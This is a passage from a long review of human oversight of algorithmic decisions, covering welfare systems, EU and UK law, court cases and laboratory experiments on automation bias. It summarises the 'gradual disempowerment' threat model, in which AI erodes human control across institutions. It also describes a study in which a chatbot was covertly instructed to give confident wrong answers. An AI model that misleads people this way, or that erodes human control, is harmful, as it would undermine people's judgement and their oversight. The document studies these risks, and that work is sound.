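Staff have always framed their leaders' options. Aghion and Tirole observe that top executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects, and that a president really controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions. A manager who stops using software to shortlist her options will probably get the shortlist from an assistant, who may choose the options less well than the software did.

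Scale is one difference. An assistant who puts aside applications with employment gaps affects only her own pile, while a filter with the same rule affects every office that uses it. A shared filter also makes decisions more uniform. Suppose a strong applicant applies to ten companies, each with a human screener who has a 50% chance of overlooking her. If the screeners' mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten overlook her is about one in a thousand. If all ten companies use the same program and it overlooks her, no manager will see her application. Human screeners share prejudices, so their mistakes are not fully independent, but their judgments usually vary somewhat.

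Software may be harder to understand than a human adviser in some ways and easier in others. A leader who has worked with a department head for years knows that he wants a bigger budget and can allow for it, but she may not know what a ranking program was built to predict. However, a company with full access to the program can rerun it with different settings and list everyone who would have made the shortlist. It can't rerun an assistant's choices in the same way. The comparison therefore depends heavily on whether the vendor's contract gives the company that access.

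### Small shifts across many institutions

A company can change its filter next year. Writing about whole economies, cultures and states, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that as AI takes over more of people's work and decisions, the changes could add up across institutions until people could no longer reverse them.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that these systems broadly serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work and judgement, so they eventually collapse if they fail to meet people's basic needs. In the United States, labour's share of national income has stayed at around 60% for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate the importance of this dependence because they have never lived without it.

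If AI replaced most human work, both kinds of influence would weaken. Strikers would have less leverage over an employer who could manage without them, and a state that taxed AI profits instead of wages would have less reason to represent its citizens. Firms that kept strict human oversight would be slower than competitors without it, and might go out of business. The surviving firms could spend their profits on lobbying for rules that favoured further automation, which would make a political remedy harder to achieve as the need for it grew. The economy might look healthy throughout. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humanity could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, even if no AI system tried to seize power.

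*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of risk as unintentional and as the work of many actors, so there may be no single decision that someone could refuse to make. For managers who use decision support, the most relevant step is competition, which gives them a reason to check less even when they would prefer to check more. But this step is a prediction about AI that outperforms people at most mental work, and Kulveit and colleagues support it by argument rather than by measuring how much control people have lost. Competition is also much weaker in government, since a county's child-protection office has no rival that could drive it out of business.

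Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario presents technology as the main force in history and people as bystanders. He argues that every feedback loop in the scenario makes the problem worse, and society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He expects people to organise, resist and change course, partly in response to what they believe AI will do. He borrows an image from Roland's *War and Technology* (2016), in which a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

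This is a fair criticism of how the scenario treats conflict, but it doesn't refute the argument. Kulveit and colleagues consider why people wouldn't notice and coordinate, and answer that losing economic power would weaken political and cultural resistance too. Jedlička would have to show that resistance can grow faster than people lose the means to resist. His historical examples, which he describes as mainly heuristic, can't establish that. His own forecast isn't reassuring either, since he thinks the expectation of advanced AI could itself cause major social upheaval.

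### Welfare systems that moved from support to control

How hard such changes are to reverse is partly an empirical question. Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, used official documents, court records, journalism and evaluations to trace six American systems over time. He distinguishes support from control mainly by who bears the loss when the software wrongly flags somebody. In a supportive system the state bears it, perhaps by helping a person who would have managed alone, while in a controlling system the recipient loses benefits or owes a penalty. Dedyaev also coded five other features, including the quality of appeals and the point at which a human steps in.

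Three of the six systems moved towards control through routine administration, and none moved back that way. Michigan started using MiDAS, a program that automatically accused about 40,000 unemployment claimants of fraud, after a single administrative decision in 2013. By Dedyaev's count, undoing this took nine years of lawsuits and legislation and a $20 million settlement, and the system still did not become a supportive one. New York's labour department made an emergency fraud-detection tool from 2020 permanent. The department publicly claimed to have prevented more than $36 billion in fraud, but couldn't document that figure when state auditors asked.

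In Illinois, authority moved through a default. The state requires people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for those on low incomes, to join a managed-care plan. If they don't choose a plan, an algorithm chooses one, and the state treats their silence as consent. The choice becomes fixed after ninety days. State law authorised the arrangement, which now covers roughly 80% of the state's Medicaid recipients.

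Dedyaev calls the mechanism an "institutional ratchet". Within one budget cycle, an agency can count the money it saved and the violations it caught, but it struggles to count the crises its help prevented. Politicians therefore find it easier to take credit for control than for help. In this account, the pressure comes from officials and legislators, and the software makes their choices hard to undo. The study is evidence that such arrangements can become entrenched, but it doesn't show that software took authority away from leaders.

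The evidence has other weaknesses. Dedyaev did all the coding alone, and he chose each case to illustrate one part of the mechanism, so the count of three out of six doesn't show how common the drift is. Conflicts also leave more documents than quiet changes do. When he rejects crises as the explanation for the drift, he relies partly on treating MiDAS as a product of the pandemic, although his own table dates it to 2013.

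Some systems didn't drift. Los Angeles County uses a predictive model to find people at risk of homelessness and offers them help. The model has no power to penalise anyone, so at worst a false alarm gives somebody help they didn't need. Dedyaev found no movement towards control over four years, although the county has not yet published its main experimental evidence on whether the programme works. Washington State's legislature twice passed laws that reinforced the supportive purpose of a system for young people leaving foster care. In Allegheny, none of the six features changed despite nine years of evaluations, press investigations and federal scrutiny. The human role at the hotline remained, but families still had no way to appeal.

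Dedyaev concludes that reversibility takes little work to build in before launch and a great deal to add later. Before signing a contract, the company with the 1,000 applicants could insist on access to every application and the right to change the filter.

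## What the law counts as human involvement

A company that buys screening software can negotiate with the vendor for access to it, but applicants are not party to that contract and have to rely on the law. In Europe, much of their legal protection depends on whether a person took part in the decision. Meaningful human involvement, the legal counterpart of meaningful human control, means that a person participated substantially enough that the decision does not count as solely automated.

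### The word "solely"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a loan or stopping a benefit would qualify. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if legislation authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can give their side, contest the result and demand that a human intervene.

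The word "solely" matters to Nadia, the hospital patient whose form arrived late at the invented benefits office. If a caseworker takes a real part in stopping her payments, Article 22 does not apply. She may have an ordinary right of appeal, but she can't use Article 22 to demand a human review, because officially she has already had one. An office therefore has an incentive to involve a caseworker but give them very little to do.

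European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in joint guidelines, under which an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. A caseworker who only compares the software's recommendation with the date on Nadia's form does not consider enough data, even if she has the power to keep paying.

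### When a score is the decision

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice decided a harder case involving SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving their SCHUFA score. When the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score, it gave only a general outline, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that it had not made a decision because it had only supplied the score to the bank.

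The court saw that this argument would leave a gap. The bank had made the decision but couldn't explain the score, while the agency could explain it but wouldn't have to because it had made no decision. The court therefore held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives it "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. Eerste Kamer (2025), a paper sent to the Dutch Senate, points out that Article 22 can therefore apply even when a human takes the final decision.

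The ruling sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and an agreement rate could not show whether it is. A better test would be how many applicants with a low score but strong evidence in their favour, such as a new job with a high salary, got the loan. The case also involved two organisations. If one agency both produces the score and makes the decision, the gap that worried the court is smaller, because the same agency can explain both.

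Tax and benefits offices often use scores to choose whom to investigate. Ten months after the SCHUFA ruling, the Dutch data protection authority accepted, in advice to its government, that an agency may select cases automatically without specific legislation if officials then assess them with meaningful human intervention and the agency has examined the risk of discrimination beforehand (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024). According to Tweede Kamer (2025), a ministerial answer to the lower house, the agency may use the selection only to decide whether to make enquiries or gather information, and nothing may happen to the person until an official has handled the case.

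This treats selection as a preliminary step, but the same authority later acknowledged that asking someone for more information could itself significantly affect them. The reasoning fits job applications even less well, because an applicant whom the software leaves off a shortlist has lost the job, while a taxpayer whom it passes over just hears nothing.

### What a reviewer needs

The authority gave its most detailed account of a proper review in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from March. The draft is meant to help organisations design a review. It has no legal force of its own, but it draws on the joint guidelines and on court decisions. The authority published final guidelines in July after hearing from companies, experts and other organisations, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making*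 (2025).

Reviewers should be able to use facts that the software lacks. A misplaced comma can make an ordinary payment look like fraud, and an address field may be empty because the person's address is secret for their protection. In another of the draft's examples, software marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late on the day of a dentist's appointment. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that the decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers are not free to decide which facts matter.

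Reviewers also need to know roughly how the software reaches its results, what data it uses and how often it is wrong. When a case requires specialist knowledge, as in medicine, one person may not be able to master both the subject and the software, so the draft suggests a team. The draft also cites an Austrian court ruling that an organisation must train and instruct its reviewers so that they don't adopt the software's results uncritically.

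Screen design can undermine meaningful human involvement. A risk score in red suggests guilt, and a label such as "potential fraudster" at the top of a file influences how a reviewer reads the rest. If reviewers work through a list of towns alphabetically, somebody in Amsterdam may be more likely to be investigated than somebody in Zoetermeer. A screen that offers only "yes" and "no" may also rule out a tailored solution that an official would once have found.

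A right to overrule the software has little effect if staff are afraid to use it. At Poland's public employment service, a handbook told staff that the system would record every change they made, including corrections to data. A trainer warned them that the ministry would check and that they would have to explain themselves. Staff rarely overruled the algorithm. Under the draft, organisations may check the quality of reviews but should not punish honest mistakes, and should watch for signs that monitoring itself deters staff from overruling the software.

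The draft recommends several tests that would reveal more than an agreement rate. An organisation can plant misleading data or wrong recommendations and see whether reviewers catch them. It can also mix in randomly chosen people whom the software did not select, or ask reviewers to decide some cases before they see the software's output and compare the two sets of decisions. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens treats the override rate only as a starting point for investigation.

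The draft links less time to less meaningful review but sets no minimum, because the right amount depends on the decision. That is sensible for a designer, but it leaves a regulator without a threshold for deciding whether three minutes were enough for a particular file.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, uses a more demanding definition in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Under this definition, oversight is meaningful only if active human involvement improves the quality of decisions. The invented reviewer who left more errors than the tool alone would have made could satisfy most of the Dutch draft, but even if she was conscientious, her oversight would not meet the EDPS definition.

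The EDPS also proposes a "presumption of automation by default" where staff rely heavily on recommendations. Under this presumption, the organisation would treat the system as if it were acting by itself and design oversight to match, for example with a screen that prompts staff to think critically. The paper expressly offers no legal interpretation, so the proposal is design advice, not a reading of Article 22. Its evidence of heavy reliance is uneven. It cites Durham police officers, who often followed a tool that predicted reoffending, as a classic case of automation bias, but frequent agreement alone doesn't prove bias.

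### Uber's drivers

Two Dutch proceedings tested a company's account of its human review. Drivers from Britain and Portugal sued Uber in Amsterdam, where it has its European headquarters, after it deactivated their accounts over alleged fraud. Uber replied that a specialist team had investigated, so the decisions were not solely automated. The district court accepted this in March 2021.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had failed to show that its employees' part in decisions about drivers was much more than symbolic. Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had, and the drivers had not had a chance to give the reviewers their side. Uber therefore had to show what its review team did, not just that the team existed. An employer that keeps only a log of approvals might find that difficult.

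The second proceeding began when a French human rights organisation complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French data protection authority, CNIL, the fine concerns temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent ones for low customer ratings. The regulators found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions, so they did not have to judge whether a review was good enough. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) adds that the authority found Uber had told drivers too little about the automation.

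Uber disputes important parts of this. It says it never automated permanent deactivations and that only 126 drivers across Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021 (Newsbeast, *Πρόστιμο 825 εκατ. ευρώ στην Uber*). It also says that people now take part in these decisions and that drivers can challenge them (Biçer, 2026, *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions*). Uber has appealed, and the fine may be overturned. PPC Land cites an analysis that found courts had annulled, or companies were contesting, close to 40% of the total value of announced GDPR fines.

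If software temporarily deactivates a driver's account before an employee reviews the case, the driver loses earnings even if the employee restores the account the next day. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said that a human being should have looked at such decisions first.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 22 applies only to solely automated decisions. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act imposes duties on the design of "high-risk" systems, even if a person makes every decision. The Act's high-risk list includes software for screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and deciding who is eligible for public benefits.

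The first paragraph of Article 14 requires providers to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The second requires oversight to aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The third requires oversight measures in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Providers can build these measures into the system, specify them for the customer to carry out, or do both.

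The fourth paragraph lists what the people who oversee the system must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The last column applies each point to Nadia's office.

| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | In Nadia's office |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results | Know that the link to hospital records fails when a hospital changes its format, and notice when patients start to lose payments |
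| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Know that four hundred correct recommendations make it tempting to approve the next one unread |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know whether "stop" means that the software looked for an excuse and found none, or that it never looked |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Keep paying Nadia |
| (e) | Intervene in the system or bring it to a safe stop | Suspend the nightly run without interrupting anybody's payments |

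The fifth paragraph, the most specific, covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Legislation may lift this requirement for policing, migration and border control if it would be disproportionate.

Point (b) is unusual because it names a psychological tendency, automation bias, in law, but it requires only awareness of it. A reviewer who knows about automation bias can still approve a file without reading it. Article 14 does not require providers to measure how many errors their customers' reviewers catch. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, but it sets no maximum caseload.

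Some decision support may fall outside these rules. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only performs a preparatory task and does not materially influence the decision. This exception never applies to a system that profiles people, even if its provider describes it as preparatory. Most tools that score applicants or claimants profile people.

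None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2027 for uses on the Act's list, such as recruitment and benefits, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Until then, Article 22 remains the main general EU rule, but it may change too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning it from an individual right into a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. PPC Land explains that under the proposal, a company would not be barred from automating a decision just because a human could have made it.

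### Britain's looser rule

Britain has already moved in that direction. It kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it. Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* described the change while the bill was still before Parliament. The old rules permitted solely automated decisions in only three situations, but the new ones generally permit them as long as people can make representations, ask for human intervention and challenge the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as Nadia's hospital records.

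The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying that test must consider, among other things, how much the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told a parliamentary committee that the Act and the government's commercial outlook had "decimated" people's protections, Computer Weekly reported.

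This criticism leaves out one advantage of the change, which is that a company that may lawfully automate has less reason to pretend that somebody checked. But the change also moves the work to the person affected, who has to find out what happened and ask for a review. PPC Land cites research by the Dutch authority in which nearly two in five Dutch residents were unaware of their right to human intervention.

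Employers may not know whether their decisions are solely automated either. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many employers with automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. A sample of 30 can't show how common the mistake is, but the finding fits the example of the manager with the shortlist of fifty, who may believe that she makes all the hiring decisions.

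In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for stronger safeguards and a new AI Bill. According to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026), it found that a human in the loop is not enough if that person lacks the information or independence to scrutinise the result. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, explains that the committee wants reviewers to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. He adds that reviewers must also be allowed and able to act on their view in the time available.

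Independence in this sense requires more than the authority to overrule. A reviewer who sees a score before she opens the file can hardly avoid being influenced by it. It may be safest for her to record her own view before seeing the score, but this takes up time that most organisations buy the software to save.

The committee's proposal has no legal force. The Information Commissioner's Office told the committee that the privacy problems were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* (2026). Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the government's deadline to respond passed without any commitments.

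### American rules

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. In April 2025, the White House budget office issued a memorandum setting rules for federal agencies. It classed AI as "high-impact" if its output serves as a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies had to test such systems before use, assess and monitor their effects, train the people who operate them, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer could waive these requirements in particular cases. The "principal basis" test resembles the one in SCHUFA, since both concern how much a decision relies on the output and not only who signs it. The memorandum does not bind private companies.

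State rules sometimes specify more exactly who the reviewer must be. Washington State lets its agencies use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review", which the statute defines as review by trained people with the authority to alter the decision.

California's privacy regulator has written one of the clearest tests of human involvement. Its rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in fields such as employment, lending and housing. A business meets the test only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision based on that analysis. A manager who has full authority but never reviews the case therefore does not count. Businesses that already use such technology have until January 2027 to comply.

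California's test still has the same weakness as Article 22. Once a company shows that a person was involved, the technology falls outside the rules, so the test works only if somebody checks what that person did.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that governments have built their rules on an assumption they never tested. He examined 41 documents from around the world. They were laws, bills and official guidance, along with manuals, policies and court cases about American criminal-justice risk scores and the Allegheny hotline tool. He sorted them by central principle into three approaches. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions. The others stressed the official's discretion to depart from the software or, in the strictest approach, required human input to be meaningful.

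Green found that lawmakers appealed to rights and dignity but seldom cited evidence that human oversight protects either. When they did mention research on how people work with algorithms, they usually expressed doubts, particularly about people relying too much on advice. Green argues that the vast majority of studies suggest people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies expect. His survey of policy documents can't establish that by itself, because it shows what the rules require, not how officials behave. The claim depends on experiments and field studies of people who receive algorithmic advice.

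Green's second argument is political, and it would matter even if reviewers did somewhat better than he expects. A promise of human oversight makes it easier to adopt a tool that the public might otherwise reject. The agency can answer criticism by pointing to the official who has the last word, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that official. Green contends that a rule meant to protect people thus helps to legitimise flawed tools.

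He wants an agency to justify a tool before using it in high-stakes decisions, and does not propose letting software decide alone or banning it from government. If the tool violates fundamental rights, is poorly suited to the decision or is untrustworthy, the agency should not use it, even with a human reviewer. Otherwise the agency has to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. It must publish this justification, and can't use the tool until the justification has been open to public review and received democratic approval.

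Nadia's office could meet the evidence requirement with an experiment. It could give caseworkers a set of old files, including late forms from hospital patients, and show half of the caseworkers the software's recommendations. If that half wrongly stopped more payments than the other half, the office could not justify using the software, even if it had performed well when tested alone.

An agency might still treat the justification as a formality, as it might the review. It could choose easy test files or hire the vendor to evaluate its own product. Public approval would help only if somebody outside the agency had the time and expertise to read the evidence. The proposal also applies only to government, so it would not help an applicant rejected by a private employer's software.

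### Why keep the duty

Evidence gathered before launch can't cover everything that happens afterwards. A hospital may change its record format a year after the public approved the software, and if that stops Nadia's payments, she will need somebody to restore them that week. Improving the approval process would not do that for her. Article 22 and similar rules give her a claim of her own, which she can take to a regulator or a court. The French drivers, for example, were able to complain about Uber's software without a study of it.

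A reviewer can be useful without being good at finding statistical errors. Most people would recognise a misplaced comma or accept a hospital stay as an excuse if they had the file and time to read it. Green himself accepts that fair treatment sometimes requires an official to depart from a rule because of someone's circumstances. Reviewers can also notice patterns that an individual claimant can't see, such as software that keeps flagging people with the same level of education.

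The harm Green describes arises mainly when a reviewer's presence exempts an organisation from other duties. Article 22 and California's rules work this way, so the person affected can lose other protections even if the review is weak. Under Article 14, a provider must meet its design duties however many people review the output. Legislators could therefore keep requiring human review but stop accepting it as a substitute for testing the tool, explaining the decision or hearing an appeal. An agency would then gain much less from a reviewer who signs off without checking the output.

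## Laboratory experiments on people who receive algorithmic advice

Green's claim that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms depends partly on laboratory experiments. In an office, a caseworker who agrees with the software may have followed it or reached the same view alone, and often nobody knows whether the decision was right. Experimenters can choose who sees the advice and select cases with known outcomes.

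### People alone, software alone and both together

In the standard experiment, some participants judge a set of cases alone, others judge the same cases with the software's advice, and researchers compare the two groups' results with each other and with those of the advice by itself. Researchers assign participants to the groups at random, so they can attribute a clear difference between the groups to the advice rather than to the kind of people who like using it.

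Experiments can compare people who receive algorithmic advice with people working alone, to test whether the advice helps, and with the software alone, to test whether the people add anything. An agency that made only the first comparison could report success even if its reviewers made a good tool's results worse.

Laboratory experiments leave out pressures that people face when they use algorithmic advice at work. A typical participant spends about twenty minutes on the task and loses a few cents for a mistake. Participants have no queue of files, no supervisor who asks about overrides and no career to protect.

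Participants in most experiments also get roughly the same information as the software, so they lack much of what a real decision-maker would know. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and risk scores, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out that a judge may notice things missing from the software's data, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. The judge may also respond to things that predict little, such as a defendant's manner or the judge's own tiredness. Participants in an experiment can't phone Nadia and learn that she is in hospital, as a good caseworker would. A poor result therefore shows that people are bad at adjusting a score, but they might still be good at finding facts it leaves out.

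### Predicting who will miss court

For *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) built a risk model from the records of 47,141 American defendants whom courts had released before trial. About 30% of them had missed a court date or been arrested again. Green and Chen then recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked each to estimate the risk of either outcome for 25 defendants from short written profiles. The control group saw only the profiles, while the treatment group also saw the model's estimates.

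Participants earned more for accurate estimates. The reward for each estimate was 1 − (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the estimated probability that the defendant would break the terms of release, and *y* is 1 if the defendant broke them and 0 otherwise. An estimate of 30% scored 0.91 if the defendant kept to the terms and 0.51 if not. The table gives the averages over 13,850 estimates. A false positive here is an estimate above the 50% threshold for a defendant who kept to the terms.

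| Who made the estimate | Average reward | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| Score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

Seeing the score helped people, but most would have done better by copying it. Their average reward rose by about three-fifths as much as it would have if they had copied the score, and their false positives fell by about two-fifths as much. Over their 25 cases, 23.7% of the people who saw the score did better than it, and 64.1% did worse.

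The participants were adjusting the predictions of a mediocre tool. Given one defendant who broke the terms of release and one who did not, the model would rate the first as the higher risk about 67% of the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review that found values between 64% and 73% for six pretrial risk instruments in use, so the model's accuracy was realistic.

Green and Chen also asked participants how confident they were and how accurate they thought the score was. More confident participants had done slightly worse, and participants' opinions of the score had no detectable relationship with its accuracy on the cases they had seen. Luck affects any forecaster's accuracy over 25 uncertain cases, so the second finding is weaker evidence against participants' judgment than it may seem, but it still undermines the common assurance that officials can tell when to rely on a tool. Participants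 did know roughly how much the score had influenced them.

The participants were members of the public, not judges, and they only had to estimate risk, whereas a judge at a bail hearing also has to protect the defendant's liberty. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, argue that better predictions need not produce better decisions when officials must balance risk against other goals. They raise the possibility that a score draws attention to risk at the expense of those goals. An experiment that rewards only accurate predictions can't detect this effect.

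### Advice that matches a stereotype

People may also follow a tool's advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the group it concerns, a tendency that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) call selective adherence. In their experiment, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. Automation bias would lead people to follow the algorithm more often than the expert, but Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no evidence that participants did so.

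A second experiment repeated the comparison and varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants tended to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. They did so whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person, so replacing the software with a human adviser would not have protected the teacher. The evidence for this selective adherence comes from this experiment alone, so it is a weak basis for predicting how officials behave.

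Green and Chen's experiment provides some independent support. They measured a score's influence as (*t* − *c*) / (*r* − *c*), where *c* is the control group's average estimate for a defendant, *r* is the score and *t* is the average estimate of people who saw the score. If people estimate 30% without the score, the score is 50% and people who see it estimate 42%, its influence is 0.6. The average was 0.61, so participants gave the score more weight than their own judgement.

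The risk score had the same influence for Black and white defendants when it was lower than participants' own estimates, but when it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. Participants also estimated a risk higher than the score for 30% of Black defendants and 22% of white defendants.

Green and Chen found that race had no separate effect on these upward adjustments once they accounted for defendants' records. Participants raised their estimates for people with more arrests and convictions, and Black defendants had more of both on average. But the model had already used this information, so participants counted it twice. Each override would still look reasonable to an auditor, because a longer record seems a sensible reason to raise an estimate.

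### Recruiters and bankers with a biased adviser

Experiments with professionals are closer to the situations that European law covers. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination, as the GDPR and the AI Act expect them to.

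Gaudeul and colleagues began with 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany, who played applicants. Each applicant added up sets of four numbers for five minutes, which stood for doing a job. Each also received 100 units of experimental money, which tripled, and chose how much to return to the lender, which stood for repaying a loan. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of software to predict who would perform well. The "generic" kind used gender and nationality, while the "fair" kind used neither. The generic kind strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

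The researchers then recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in the two countries. They randomly assigned 460 to choose applicants without software, 474 to use the fair software and 477 to use the generic software. Each professional chose between two applicants twelve times, and their pay depended on how one of the chosen applicants had performed. Those with software saw its grade for each applicant, with plus and minus signs for each characteristic. The researchers explicitly warned professionals with the generic software that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

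Professionals given the discriminatory software were as likely to follow it as their colleagues were to follow the fair software, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair software reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Before seeing any applicants, 51% of the professionals had said they preferred men and 60% that they preferred Germans. Professionals in each country tended to favour their own nationals. Some overrode the fair software to act on these preferences. Professionals with software acted on their preferences about as much as those without it.

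Participants may have recognised the bias and followed the advice anyway. The experiment paid them for choosing productive applicants and trustworthy borrowers, and the generic software was the better predictor on the researchers' measure, at about 91% accuracy against 85%, although the researchers did not check this on a separate set of applicants. Even a recruiter who understood the warning therefore had a financial reason to accept the advice. A small group of participants who volunteered for follow-up interviews said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the advice.

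This failure lies more in the overseer's aims than in their attention. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to disregard a system's output, but that does little for an applicant if the overseer's bonus depends on following the output. The experiment also gives reason to doubt that warnings are enough. Under Article 14, overseers should also be aware of automation bias, and the professionals in this experiment had an even more specific warning about the tool they were using.

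### Cognitive surrender

The experiments with risk scores and applicants used software that gave a number or a grade, whereas a chatbot gives a fluent answer with reasons. People increasingly use chatbots while they think. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from offloading, in which a person deliberately hands over part of a task, as with a calculator, but keeps control of the reasoning.

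The three experiments, with 1,372 participants, used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a puzzle of this type, a folder and a pen cost £2.20 together, and the folder costs £2 more than the pen. The pen costs 10p, but many people say 20p. Participants could ask a chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each time with a short, confident rationale.

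In the first experiment, 359 people came to a university laboratory. Those without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when it would give the right answer and 31.5% when it would give the wrong one. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people working alone, and their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers rose.

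Shaw and Nave emphasise that people who opened the chat followed wrong advice about 80% of the time. However, people opened the chat for only about half of the puzzles, presumably more often when they were stuck, so they asked for and followed wrong advice on about 42% of the puzzles where the chatbot was set to give it. The wrong answers were also the ones that people tend to give anyway, so somebody who already thinks the pen costs 20p and asks a chatbot that agrees has not necessarily surrendered their judgement. The drop of 14 percentage points in correct answers is a better estimate of the harm, because it compares people randomly assigned to different conditions.

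The same figures show that the chatbot was useful overall. If it was wrong half the time, people with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles, more than people working alone did. At these rates, access would lower the total score only if the chatbot were wrong on more than about 64% of the puzzles.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (July 2026) reports five experiments in which the advice was usually wrong. Participants with access to it almost stopped admitting that they did not know. When no money was at stake, they answered more questions than people without AI but got fewer right, so the advice must have led them to get some questions wrong that they would otherwise have got right. This matters for officials because they often have a better option than guessing. A supervisor at the Allegheny hotline, for example, can send a report back for more information,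 but only if she notices that she doesn't know enough.

Shaw and Nave's second experiment gave some participants thirty seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, the time limit cut correct answers from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, those with the time limit solved 71.3% of the puzzles when the chatbot was right, far more than the 46.9% that people solved alone without a time limit. When the chatbot was wrong, they solved only 12.1%, compared with 20.4% for people who also used it at least twice but had no time limit.

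The software might help an overloaded office get through its queue, and average accuracy might well rise, but overloaded staff would also be least able to correct the software when it failed. Across the three experiments, people who had asked for advice and received a wrong answer rejected it and found the right one 19.7% of the time, but under the time limit this fell to 6.2%.

Wharton Executive Education (2026) says the findings have significant implications for managers. They may, but each puzzle had one correct answer, which participants could work out in a minute or two from the words on the screen. A manager choosing between two suppliers has no such answer to find, and she may know a good deal about the suppliers that the software's summary omits.

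### When a reliable system starts to fail

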